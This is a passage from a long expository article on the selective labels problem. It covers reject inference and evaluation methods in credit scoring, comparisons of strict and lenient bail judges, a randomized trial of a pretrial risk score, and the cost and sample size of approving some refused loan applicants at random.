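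Defenders of reject inference have mostly reported modest gains. In *Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring*, Chen and Åstebro (2012) found that their method classified applicants better than traditional methods when labels were missing not at random. In an earlier study by Meester, labeling refused applicants with a model helped for an instalment loan but did slightly worse than ignoring them for a revolving credit product.

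Ehrhardt and colleagues compared the common methods on simulated data and on loans from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, a large European lender, and found that none was consistently best. They argue that most published comparisons could not have shown which method is best, because researchers usually tested the methods only on approved applicants. Some researchers test on refused applicants with inferred labels, which Ehrhardt and colleagues call deceptive. Ehrhardt and colleagues instead applied a stricter approval rule to loans that had already been made, so they knew the outcomes of the people they "refused". But they acknowledge that a real lender's refusals may follow a different pattern, so these experiments are not conclusive either.

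### A lender that approved almost everyone

In 1997, a British lender approved nearly everyone who applied for one of its credit products, accepting the losses to learn about all its applicants. Banasik, Crook and Thomas studied these records in a 2003 paper, and Banasik and Crook returned to them several times. About 35% of the 12,208 applicants were bad, meaning that the lender transferred their accounts to debt recovery within 12 months. The lender had also recorded which applicants it would normally have approved.

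Under those normal decisions, reject inference had almost no room to improve the model. A model trained only on people the lender would normally approve had an AUC of 0.782 among all applicants, compared with 0.784 for a model trained on everyone. The lender would normally have approved about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those were bad borrowers. Banasik and Crook suggest that this group already contained enough bad borrowers for the model to learn to identify them.

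To see what would happen under stricter policies, Crook and Banasik built an approval rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and applied it to the 9,668 from England and Wales. The bad rate ranged from 11% in the safest fifth to 55% in the riskiest. They gave the approval rule a few features that the repayment model lacked, including the time since the applicant's last county court judgment, to imitate the effect of staff overrides and of features that a lender stops using. They then trained models on the safest fifth, the safest two-fifths and so on. The table gives the AUCs they reported.

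| Share approved | Tested on approved applicants only | Tested on all applicants | Tested on all applicants, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| 60% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 80% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 100% | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

Knowing the missing outcomes could have improved the model more when the approval rate was low. At a 20% approval rate, the model's AUC among all applicants was 0.023 below that of the model trained on everyone, and at 80% the difference was only 0.001. Evaluating the model only on accepted applicants overstated its AUC by 0.083 at the 20% rate, a much larger discrepancy.

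Reweighting made the ranking worse when approval rates were low, which is when lenders would most want it to help. Banasik and Crook traced the problem to a small group of borrowers. At the 20% approval rate, the training data contained 1,289 approved applicants, and the approval model wrongly predicted that 167 of them would be refused. Reweighting used these 167 to represent all 5,157 refused applicants. According to the published counts, 10% of the 167 were bad, compared with 39% of the people they represented. The 167 repaid like other approved applicants, as one would expect when approval depends on features the model lacks.

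The other methods made very little difference. At the 20% rate, the bivariate probit had an AUC of 0.784, the same to three decimal places as an ordinary probit without the correction. Hard cutoff labeling, which Crook and Banasik called "both useless and harmless", classified 69.8% of all applicants correctly, compared with 70.2% for the uncorrected model.

Knowing the overall bad rate helped more. The researchers had set each model's cut-off so that the predicted number of bad borrowers matched the actual number in its training data. Only 11% of the safest fifth were bad, compared with 33% of all English and Welsh applicants, so the model trained on that fifth had a cut-off that was far too lenient. When they reset the cut-off using the overall bad rate and left the ranking unchanged, the share of applicants classified correctly rose from 70.2% to 72.6%, compared with 73.7% for a model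 trained on all applicants. About two-thirds of the possible improvement therefore came from knowing only how many applicants were bad. A lender that refuses most applicants does not normally know this number.

### Training on refused applicants at Monedo

Kozodoi and colleagues instead used a sample of applicants whom Monedo had approved at random. They trained models on the 39,579 normally approved applicants (39% bad) and 18,047 refused ones, then tested the models on the 1,967 random approvals (66% bad). Each application had 2,409 features, compared with 46 in the British data.

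The number of refused applicants in the data does not reflect how often Monedo refused people. If it had approved 69% of applicants, as the counts imply, the overall bad rate could not exceed 58% even if every refused applicant defaulted, yet the overall rate was 66%. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical approval rate at 20% to 40%. At those rates, roughly 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted, assuming that the random sample and the approved applicants came from the same population.

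Their own training method, bias-aware self-learning, changes ordinary self-learning in several ways:

- It first drops the refused applicants who are least like the approved ones, because the model's predictions for them are unreliable. It also drops those who are most similar, because they add little information.
- A simple logistic regression assigns the labels, while a more powerful tree-based model makes the final predictions. The logistic regression gives better-calibrated probabilities and is less likely to overfit the approved applicants.
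- In each round, it labels only a random selection of refused applicants with very high or very low scores, and it labels more of them bad than good.
- It stops when the estimated performance of the final model no longer improves.

The table shows how models trained with each method performed on the random-approval sample. The bad rate is calculated for the applicants each model would approve and averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

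| Training method | AUC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label all refused applicants bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman two-step model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every refused applicant as bad seriously hurt performance, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. Hard cutoff augmentation, parcelling, reweighting and the two-step model each improved the AUC by less than 0.01, and two of them slightly increased the bad rate. Bias-aware self-learning did best on both measures, lowering the bad rate by 1.8 percentage points compared with ignoring refused applicants. Most of its advantage came from filtering out some refused applicants before the labeling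 step. In simulations with known outcomes for all applicants, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by training only on approved applicants.

The simulations also help explain the Heckman model's uneven record. It did very badly when a scorecard made every decision, but it outperformed bias-aware self-learning when staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions using information the scorecard lacked. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its data did not suit the Heckman model. A bank whose staff make many decisions might get a different ranking of the methods.

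### Bayesian evaluation

Kozodoi and colleagues also used refused applicants to test models. Their method, Bayesian evaluation, starts from a prior, which here means an estimated probability of default for each refused applicant. They suggest taking it from the scores the lender used when it made its decisions, or from rescoring the applicants with a model it used in the past. The procedure is:

1. Set aside a test set of approved applicants, whose labels are real, and refused applicants, who have none.
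2. Give each refused applicant a random label, using the prior as the chance that the label is "bad".
3. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, for the new model on the whole test set.
4. Draw new random labels and repeat, keeping a running average of the results.
5. Stop when another round barely changes the average.

The lender in the example could use the default rates from its three score bands as the prior. Each refused applicant would then have a 1%, 5% or 17% chance of a bad label, so about 40 of the 400 would be bad in a typical round and the overall bad rate would average 7%. If the refused applicants' true risk were twice as high, the true overall rate would be 11%. Running more rounds would reduce the random variation in the average but would not move it closer to 11%, because every round would use the same incorrect prior.

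At Monedo, the prior was good enough to cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 with accepted-only evaluation to 0.011. It also cut the error in the estimated bad rate among people the model would approve from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Reweighting did not reduce the AUC error, which was 0.128. The team also adapted a doubly robust estimator, the type that Ulichney and Coston found accurate in their simulations, but its error in the bad rate was 11.7 percentage points. The team attributes this to the large number of features and the changes needed to apply the estimator to lending.

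A lender cannot replace this procedure with a standard discount on its accepted-only AUC, because that AUC can be too high or too low. It was too high at the British lender. But *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) reported an AUC of 0.73 among approved applicants and 0.80 in the random sample. Its data came from Kreditech, as the company in the later study was then called.

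Bayesian evaluation tests models on inferred labels, a practice Ehrhardt and colleagues warn against. Here, the random-approval sample provided an independent check that the results were close to the truth. A lender without such a sample could follow the same steps and get an equally precise-looking answer, but it could not tell whether its prior was as good as Monedo's.

### Why correcting the evaluation helped more

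A model can learn a lot about how to rank all applicants from data on approved applicants alone. At Monedo, a model trained only on approved applicants had an AUC of 0.798 in the random sample. The labels added by reject inference come mostly from models trained on those same applicants, so they add little information and introduce some errors.

Evaluation is different because its result depends directly on who is in the test set. Leaving out the refused applicants removes most of the bad ones, and adding them back with even roughly correct risk estimates brings the result much closer to the truth. Similarly, in the British data, knowing the overall bad rate helped the researchers more than better coefficients did.

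In the version published in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2025, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that bias-aware self-learning would increase the expected return by up to 2.07 percentage points per dollar lent, and Bayesian evaluation by up to 5.76 points. The larger figure comes from a scenario in which a lender sets its approval rate using each evaluation method. Accepted-only evaluation makes riskier applicants look safer than they are, so the lender approves too many. The team did not have Monedo's actual loan terms, so they assumed an average loan of $375 and average interest of about 17%, based on US figures. The gain from better evaluation was small when defaults cost the lender either very little or almost the whole loan.

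Much of this benefit depends on the quality of the prior. In the simulations, Bayesian evaluation with a perfect prior was accurate at every approval rate. With a prior taken from a model trained only on approved applicants, the typical error in the estimated bad rate was still about 9 percentage points, compared with 20 for accepted-only evaluation. The team also corrupted the prior by flipping labels at random or shifting all the probabilities up or down. The estimates got worse but generally stayed closer to the truth than those from accepted-only evaluation, though that method's large error makes this a weak test.

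Kozodoi and colleagues recommend a test set of approved and refused applicants from the same period, in the same proportions as among all applicants. A lender that deleted its refused applications, perhaps for privacy reasons, cannot use the method.

### The kickout metric

Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues had earlier proposed a test that needs no labels for refused applicants, real or inferred. Their kickout metric compares a model trained only on approved applicants with one trained after reject inference. The original model selects people from a test set of approved applicants. The new model then selects from a larger set that also includes refused applicants, so some of the people chosen by the original model lose their places. All of these people had loans, so the lender knows whether they repaid. The published formula simplifies to:

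kickout = (share of selected bad borrowers who are dropped) − (share of selected good borrowers who are dropped)

Suppose the original model selects 100 borrowers, 10 of them bad. If the new model drops 4 of the 10 bad borrowers and 18 of the 90 good ones, the kickout is 40% − 20%, or 0.2. A score of 1 means the new model dropped all the bad borrowers and none of the good ones. Dropping borrowers at random would give a score of about 0.

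The metric does not account for whether the refused applicants who gain approval would repay. In the example, 22 approved applicants lose their places, and 4 of them (18%) have bad loans. If 22 refused applicants replaced them and 30% of the replacements defaulted, the lender would have more defaults than before despite the positive score. The inventors assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones on average, which makes this outcome more likely. They also assume that all bad loans are equally costly and all good loans equally profitable.

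Some evidence suggests that the metric is useful anyway. The 2019 team ranked 28 versions of self-learning by kickout and by AUC on the random-approval sample, and the two rankings were moderately correlated (0.41). The usual test, AUC on approved applicants, had a correlation of almost exactly zero with AUC on the random-approval sample, so it did not help in choosing among these models. This is one result from one lender, and all 28 models used the same basic method.

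Ribeiro and Raimundo found that a model's kickout can change greatly with the approval rate, so they averaged it over every rate from 1% to 100%. They tested this average on LendingClub's data from 2009 to 2012. In most years, a model that ignored refused applicants had the best AUC among approved borrowers, while the researchers' own reject inference method had the best average kickout. Another method had the lowest AUC in every year but the highest kickout in the later years. Nobody knows whether LendingClub's refused applicants would have repaid, so we can't tell from this data which measure gave the better model the better score. LendingClub recorded only nine features for refused applicants, compared with 151 for approved ones, so the researchers estimated the missing features from similar approved borrowers. This probably made the refused applicants look more like approved ones than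 they were.

Their second dataset, 307,507 loans from the lender Home Credit, could have provided a better test. The researchers treated the riskier borrowers as refused by ignoring their labels, and they could have used those labels to check whether models with a high kickout chose better replacements. But the paper evaluates the models only by kickout and by AUC among the remaining "approved" borrowers. It also uses kickout, with ten times the weight of AUC, to choose which version of its own method to report. A high kickout is therefore a reason to examine a model further, but weak evidence that the people the model would newly approve will repay.

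### Refused applicants and people who never applied

The British and Monedo data show directly how refused applicants behave when they get a loan, but only for those lenders' products and the people who applied for them. Even the British records are slightly incomplete, because people had to ask for information about the product before applying, and the lender turned away a few at that stage without keeping data on them.

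These tests leave out people who never applied. The lender has no application data to place them in a score band and no past score to use as a prior. Some may have stayed away because they expected a refusal, and others because they did not need to borrow, so they could differ from applicants who look the same on paper. Advertising in a new area would also change the mix of applicants, and Bayesian evaluation needs a test set that matches the people the model will score. If the lender in the example had approved all 1,000 of its applicants, it would know all their outcomes but still have no repayment records for the people with no credit file.

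## Comparisons of strict and lenient decision-makers

Records may already contain some of the outcomes that reject inference has to estimate, because a more lenient official approved similar people. If cases are assigned at random, strict and lenient officials see the same mix of people on average, so the lenient officials' records include outcomes for the kinds of people that strict officials turned away.

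Most research of this kind concerns bail. In New York City, a rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts in five county courthouses, and most defendants see a judge shortly after their arrest. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) argue that police, lawyers and defendants could hardly predict which judge would hear a case. They also tested whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was, comparing only cases from the same court and period. They found no statistically significant relation for either Black defendants (p = 0.10) or white defendants (p = 0.30).

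### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which compares a model with human judges without estimating any missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 fail to return. Contraction then works as follows:

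1. Take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record.
2. Rank them by the model's estimated risk and remove the 30 riskiest, as if the model had detained them.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 60.
4. Compare that number with the failures among the strict judge's 60.

If 12 of the 30 removed defendants failed to return, 6 failures remain, compared with 9 under the strict judge. Both policies detain 40 of 100 similar defendants, so the model's policy does better at the same release rate. Removing 30 people at random would leave about 12 failures, so the strict judge also does better than chance.

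Contraction works even with unmeasured confounding. For example, the lenient judge may have released some people because of their behavior in the courtroom, which is not in the data. The analyst has outcomes for all 90 people the judge released and only considers detaining more of them, so the missing outcomes of people the judge detained are not needed.

The method needs random assignment, or something close to it. It also assumes that judges affect whether people return only by releasing or detaining them. If the lenient judge also arranged reminders of court dates, the 90 people released would return more often than they would have under another judge. The judges also need many more than 100 cases each, since a difference between 6 and 9 failures could easily be due to chance.

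The model also never chooses from all 100 defendants. The 10 people the lenient judge detained stay detained, so the method tests a combination of the model and that judge. Suppose the model alone would have released 4 of those 10 detainees in place of 4 people who did return to court. If those 4 detainees had all failed to return, there would have been 10 failures, more than under the strict judge. The result is therefore more trustworthy when the model and the lenient judge mostly agree about whom to detain.

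Contraction cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. A policy that releases 95 of 100 defendants must release at least 5 of the 10 whom this judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have returned to court. Of the 90 whom the judge released, 18 failed to return, so releasing all 100 could lead to anywhere from 18 to 28 failures.

### The New York bail study

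Several of the same researchers compared New York judges in this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), using records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Their model estimated the risk of failing to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law when setting bail. For convenience, they call failure to appear "crime".

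Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The model had therefore identified a risky group. But the judges might have known these defendants were risky and released them anyway, because they were reluctant to jail anyone before trial.

The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency to separate these explanations. If judges rank defendants accurately and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. The second most lenient group could have made all the detentions it added, compared with the most lenient group, from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there.

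The table compares the stricter judges' results with what they could have achieved by following the model's ranking. All changes are relative to the most lenient group.

| Policy | Increase in share jailed | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' actual decisions | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Model's ranking, same reduction in crime | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Model's ranking, same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

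Like contraction, this comparison only adds detentions to those of the most lenient judges, so it doesn't require outcomes for people those judges jailed. The study's best-known results do require such outcomes, because they come from a simulation in which the model decides every case and releases some people whom judges had jailed. The simulated policy reduced crime by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people in jail by about 42% with the same amount of crime.

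To get these figures, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. This assumes selection on observables, which is doubtful when judges see and hear things that the data omit. The team reports qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about this hidden information, but the simulated gains are still less certain than the figures in the table.

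The researchers also tested whether the hidden information helped judges. They trained a second model to predict each judge's decision from the recorded facts, then simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. This "predicted judge" had none of the information from the courtroom, yet it far outperformed the real judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly worsened their decisions.

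Judges may also have goals besides preventing missed court dates, so some apparent mistakes may be deliberate. Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York judges, allowing for a range of such goals and private information. According to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

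Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated how often defendants would miss court or be rearrested if all of them were released, including those whom every judge would detain. A randomly assigned judge who released everyone would provide a direct measure of this rate, but no such judge exists, so they extrapolated from actual judges. Their data covered 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges, who released 73% of defendants.

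In the two-judge example, the strict judge released 60 of 100 people, and 9 of them (15%) failed to return. The lenient judge released 90 of 100, and 18 of them (20%) failed to return. A straight line through these two points gives a failure rate of about 22% if everyone is released, which implies that about 4 of the 10 people the lenient judge detained would have failed to return. Without the extrapolation, the rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. The single estimate assumes that the line stays straight above a release rate of 90%, where there are no data.

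Arnold and colleagues needed estimates of average risk among white and Black defendants to measure discrimination in judges' release decisions. Judges released white defendants more often, but part of the gap might have reflected differences in risk. With the estimates, the researchers could compare release rates for people with the same potential for misconduct. They attributed 62% of the gap, or 4.2 of 6.8 percentage points, to judges treating equally risky people differently.

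A later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), extends the method to testing and training models. It extrapolates the average outcome and its relation to each model input, such as prior convictions. These quantities are enough to fit a linear model for all defendants and calculate its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. Correcting for selection reduced this error by about 12.5% compared with a model trained only on released defendants.

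The researchers did not have to extrapolate far, since some judges released at least 85% of defendants, and other methods of extrapolation gave similar results. But they used the same extrapolated quantities to correct the model and to estimate how much its accuracy improved. If the extrapolation is wrong, that estimate may be wrong too, and there are no outcomes for detained defendants to check it against.

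Differences in skill can also mislead researchers who compare judges. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges deciding negligence cases. The most accurate judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable. The least accurate finds 55% and 45% liable. In a population that is 60% negligent, the most accurate judge finds more people liable overall (59% against 51%) and so looks stricter, despite being far more lenient toward careful people.

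Contraction does not assume that judges are equally skilled, because it only compares the results of two policies. Arnold and colleagues do not assume this either, but differences in skill can still distort the line they extrapolate. If the lenient judges in New York were also better at spotting risk, failures would rise slowly as release rates rose, and a straight line would underestimate the risk of the people nobody released. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, also use differences between decision-makers to train models. They give conditions under which the data determine a model's error exactly, but call them overly strong.

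### Inconsistent decisions in hospitals and hiring

Decisions can vary even among officials with the same job and policies. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) compared emergency department shifts that tested more patients for heart attacks with shifts that tested fewer. Doctors tested many patients whom a risk model rated as low-risk and who did not benefit. They also failed to test some high-risk patients, who went on to suffer serious health problems or die. Outcomes are easier to check in medicine than in lending, because an untested patient's later heart attack may still appear in hospital records.

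Even a single decision-maker who is strict on some days and lenient on others can reveal outcomes for people who are usually rejected. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studied a large company that was hiring software engineers. Its human screeners tended to pass over candidates from less prestigious colleges, or without a referral or work experience, but not consistently. Suppose screeners interview only 50 of 1,000 such candidates, depending on how they feel that day. If their mood is unrelated to the candidates' ability, the 50 interview results are representative of all 1,000.

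Cowgill shows mathematically that a model can correct the screeners' bias only if their choices vary enough. If they almost never interview a certain kind of candidate, a model trained on their records will repeat the bias or make it worse. Removing the bias completely requires extreme conditions, so Cowgill expects that models will more realistically reduce it.

The assumption of randomness is less plausible for these choices than for a court's calendar. A screener may have picked an unusual candidate because of something impressive that was missing from the data, in which case the 50 would be better than the rest. The company's records could not show whether this had happened, but Cowgill also ran a field experiment in which the model randomly overrode the screeners' interview decisions.

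Candidates chosen by the model but not by the screeners were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those chosen by both. The interviewers did not know how candidates had been selected. The candidates chosen only by the model were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. As Cowgill's theory predicts, the gains were largest among the kinds of candidates whom screeners had usually rejected but had judged inconsistently.

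### A randomized trial of a risk score

Researchers can also randomize what information an official sees. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go free without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests.

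A decision counts as wrong in two cases. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then rearrested. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. False positives are impossible to count directly, because nobody knows whether the people given cash bail would have been rearrested on a signature bond. The trial can still reveal whether showing the score changes the number of false positives.

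Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge gives 700 people signature bonds, and 140 of them are rearrested while 560 are not. With the score, the judge gives 720 people signature bonds, and 150 are rearrested while 570 are not. Let N be the number of people in each group who would not be rearrested on a signature bond. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. There are N − 560 false positives without the score and N − 570 with it, so showing the score prevents 10 false positives, whatever N is. It also adds 10 false negatives, so the total number of errors stays the same.

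This calculation does not require selection on observables, because it compares whole groups rather than the people released within them. It does require that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and that changed the defendant's behavior. The researchers also assumed that seeing scores in earlier cases does not affect the judge's later decisions, and they used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

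### The judge, the score and both together

In the real trial, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's error rate, overall or for any race or sex group they examined.

It is harder to test what would happen if the PSA made every decision, since it never did so in the trial. The table uses figures from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues to show in how many cases the judge and the PSA agreed or disagreed.

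| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

When the judge and the PSA agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases do not affect the comparison. When the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, the records show who was right. The uncertainty comes from the 89 people who got cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond. If all 89 would have been rearrested, the PSA was wrong about every one of them, and if none would have been, the judge was wrong about every one. Without further information, the possible values for the difference in error rates span 178 out of 943 cases, or about 19 percentage points. The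 cases in which the judge saw the score have fewer disagreements of this kind and give a range of about 15 points.

Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios the result was ambiguous, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a large language model, and its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail too.

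This result is hard to compare with that of the New York study, where a model outperformed judges, because that study compared the model and the judges at the same jailing rate. Here, in the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. A stricter system will tend to have more false positives even if it ranks people equally well. The PSA is also a simple formula with a fixed rule for turning scores into recommendations. Its poor result in one county, based on about 40% of the trial's cases, is weak evidence of how a better model with a different cut-off would do.

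Algorithmic recommendations can also affect decisions for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake when an algorithm recommended the same decision.

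### Applying the trial's logic to lending

In a commentary on the trial, D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, applies its logic to lending, having met the selective labels problem while advising a company that made very small loans. D'Amour shows that a lender running a randomized trial of this kind needs only two familiar figures for each group: the approval rate and the failure rate, meaning approved loans that default as a share of all applications. If c is the cost of wrongly refusing someone relative to wrongly approving someone, then

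change in cost = (1 + c) × (change in failure rate) − c × (change in approval rate)

In the example with 1,000 cases in each group, showing the score raised the failure rate by 1 percentage point and the approval rate by 2. If both errors are equally costly (c = 1), the change in cost is zero. If a wrong refusal is twice as costly (c = 2), the cost falls by 1 point. D'Amour notes that the lender mostly bears the cost of wrong approvals, while applicants bear the cost of wrong refusals, so choosing c partly means deciding how much weight to give each party's losses.

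The commentary also explains how a lender can learn more about a model by combining two groups of decisions than by using the most lenient group alone. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 similar applicants to each of two teams, and a model would approve 500 of each team's applicants. The careful team approves 300 of its 500, of whom 295 repay and 5 default. The lenient team approves 320 of its 500, of whom 260 repay and 60 default.

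Using only the lenient team's records, the lender knows that at least 60 of the model's 500 choices would default and at least 260 would repay, so the model's bad rate is between 12% and 48%. But the careful team found 295 people who repaid. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, at least about 295 of the model's choices would repay in either group, which lowers the upper limit to 41%. The original work on selective labels suggested comparing the model only with the most lenient decision-maker, and D'Amour points out that this gives a wider range.

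### Automated lenders and people everyone refuses

These methods suit a lender that assigns applications to staff at random. If two officers had each handled 500 of the running example's 1,000 applications, and one approved 350 and the other 250, the lender could test models at approval rates of up to 70%. It would also need to make sure the officers offered the same loan terms, since a higher interest rate could itself cause defaults.

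Many lenders instead use one automated scorecard with one cut-off, so there is no disagreement between decision-makers to study. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this situation as repeated rounds in which a lender publishes a model, people respond to it, and the lender sees outcomes only for those who score above the cut-off. The paper proves that retraining only on accepted people can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one that remains the best choice once people have responded to it.

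An automated lender's history may still contain some useful variation. Arnold and colleagues suggest that policy or price changes could serve the same purpose as random assignment if they were unrelated to the applicants. For example, a lender that lowered its minimum credit score from 660 to 640 for such unrelated reasons would learn how people between those scores repay, but nothing about people with a score of 550. Comparing separate lenders is less reliable, because applicants choose where to apply and may avoid lenders they expect to refuse them.

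The most lenient official's overall approval rate does not show whether overlap holds, because even if it is high, every official may refuse the same group. A judge who releases 90% of defendants may detain everyone accused of a certain crime, and if the other judges do the same, there are no post-release outcomes for those defendants.

Agreement of this kind is most likely when a decision seems obvious. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses predictions of neurological recovery. Some patients' outcomes are never observed because of judgments about their prospects, and the model is meant to support those same judgments. If every doctor considers a case hopeless, comparing doctors cannot show whether they are right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using such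 agreement in place of the missing label, which assumes that experts are right when they agree.

This comparison can also fail for people with no credit file. If some loan officers approve them and others don't, a lender can learn from the difference. If every officer requires a credit score, even random assignment of applicants to officers will produce no repayment records for them, and the lender will have to approve some of them deliberately to find out how they repay.

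## Approving some rejected applicants to observe the result

The most direct way for a lender to learn how refused applicants repay is to lend to a random sample of them. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants randomly selects 40 of the 400 it would normally refuse and approves them on its usual terms. If 8 of the 40 default, it can estimate that 20% of the 400, or 80 people, would have defaulted. Adding the 30 defaults among approved applicants gives an estimated default rate of 11% among all 1,000.

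The estimate is still rough because it is based on only 40 loans. The 95% margin of error is 12 percentage points either way for refused applicants and 5 for all applicants, meaning that ranges this wide would include the true figure in about 95% of such samples. The overall bad rate is therefore probably between 6% and 16%. Before the lottery, the lender's records were consistent with any rate from 3% to 43%.

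The lottery also makes the selection-on-observables assumption true by design. Every refused applicant had the same one-in-ten chance, so each of the 40 winners represents 10 refused applicants, and unrecorded information can't affect who wins. This works only if nobody interferes with the draw. If a loan officer turned down the 10 winners who looked worst, the other 30 would make refused applicants seem safer than they are.

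Randomly approving even a few rejected applicants can provide evidence that statistical corrections cannot. Bücker could not determine from a German bank's records how strongly hidden information had affected its approvals. If the bank had approved a random 2% of the 5,780 applicants it refused, it would have had about 116 outcomes to compare with those of its normal borrowers.

### Sample size and cost

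Consider a larger lender that refuses 10,000 people a month and approves 2% of them, or 200, at random. If 25% of the 200 default, the 95% margin is about 6 points:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 0.06

If a lender approves 200 applicants it would normally refuse and 50 of them default, the default rate among refused applicants is probably between 19% and 31%. If each loan is $500 and the lender loses 80% of it on default, the 50 defaults cost 50 × $500 × 0.8 = $20,000. Interest from the 150 borrowers who repay would offset part of this.

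Halving the margin takes four times as many loans and costs four times as much.

| Refused applicants approved | 95% margin at a 25% bad rate | Expected gross losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 points | $1,000 |
| 50 | 12 points | $5,000 |
| 200 | 6 points | $20,000 |
| 800 | 3 points | $80,000 |

Measuring how well a model ranks people takes more data. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 estimated from 50 defaulters and 150 repayers has a margin of error of about 0.08, so a month's sample would rarely show which of two similar models is better. Training a model takes even more data. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) reports simulations in which accuracy leveled off only after 6,000 to 60,000 borrowers, depending on the dataset and the type of model.

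Estimates for small groups are especially imprecise. A group that makes up 5% of refused applicants would receive about 10 of the 200 loans, which gives a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. Even if the group's true bad rate were 25%, there would be a 6% chance that none of the 10 defaulted.

The lender needs about 200 loans to the group's members to reduce the group's margin of error to 6 points. It could wait 20 months, or it could approve 200 of the group's 500 refused members in one month, at an extra cost of about $19,000. If it oversamples the group this way, it has to weight the results when it estimates the bad rate for all refused applicants. Each of the 200 would represent 2.5 people, while each of the 190 borrowers from outside the group would represent 50.

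US law generally bars lenders from using race or sex in credit decisions, so a US lender would have to oversample on something else, such as the lack of a credit file. Oversampling also works only for people who apply. The lender in the running example received no applications from people without a credit file, so it would need to invite some, and the results would reflect the kind of people who accept.

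### Uniform, near-cutoff and targeted samples

A uniform random sample gives every refused applicant the same chance of approval, so the results apply to all of them. However, many of the loans go to people the lender would be unlikely to approve under any policy.

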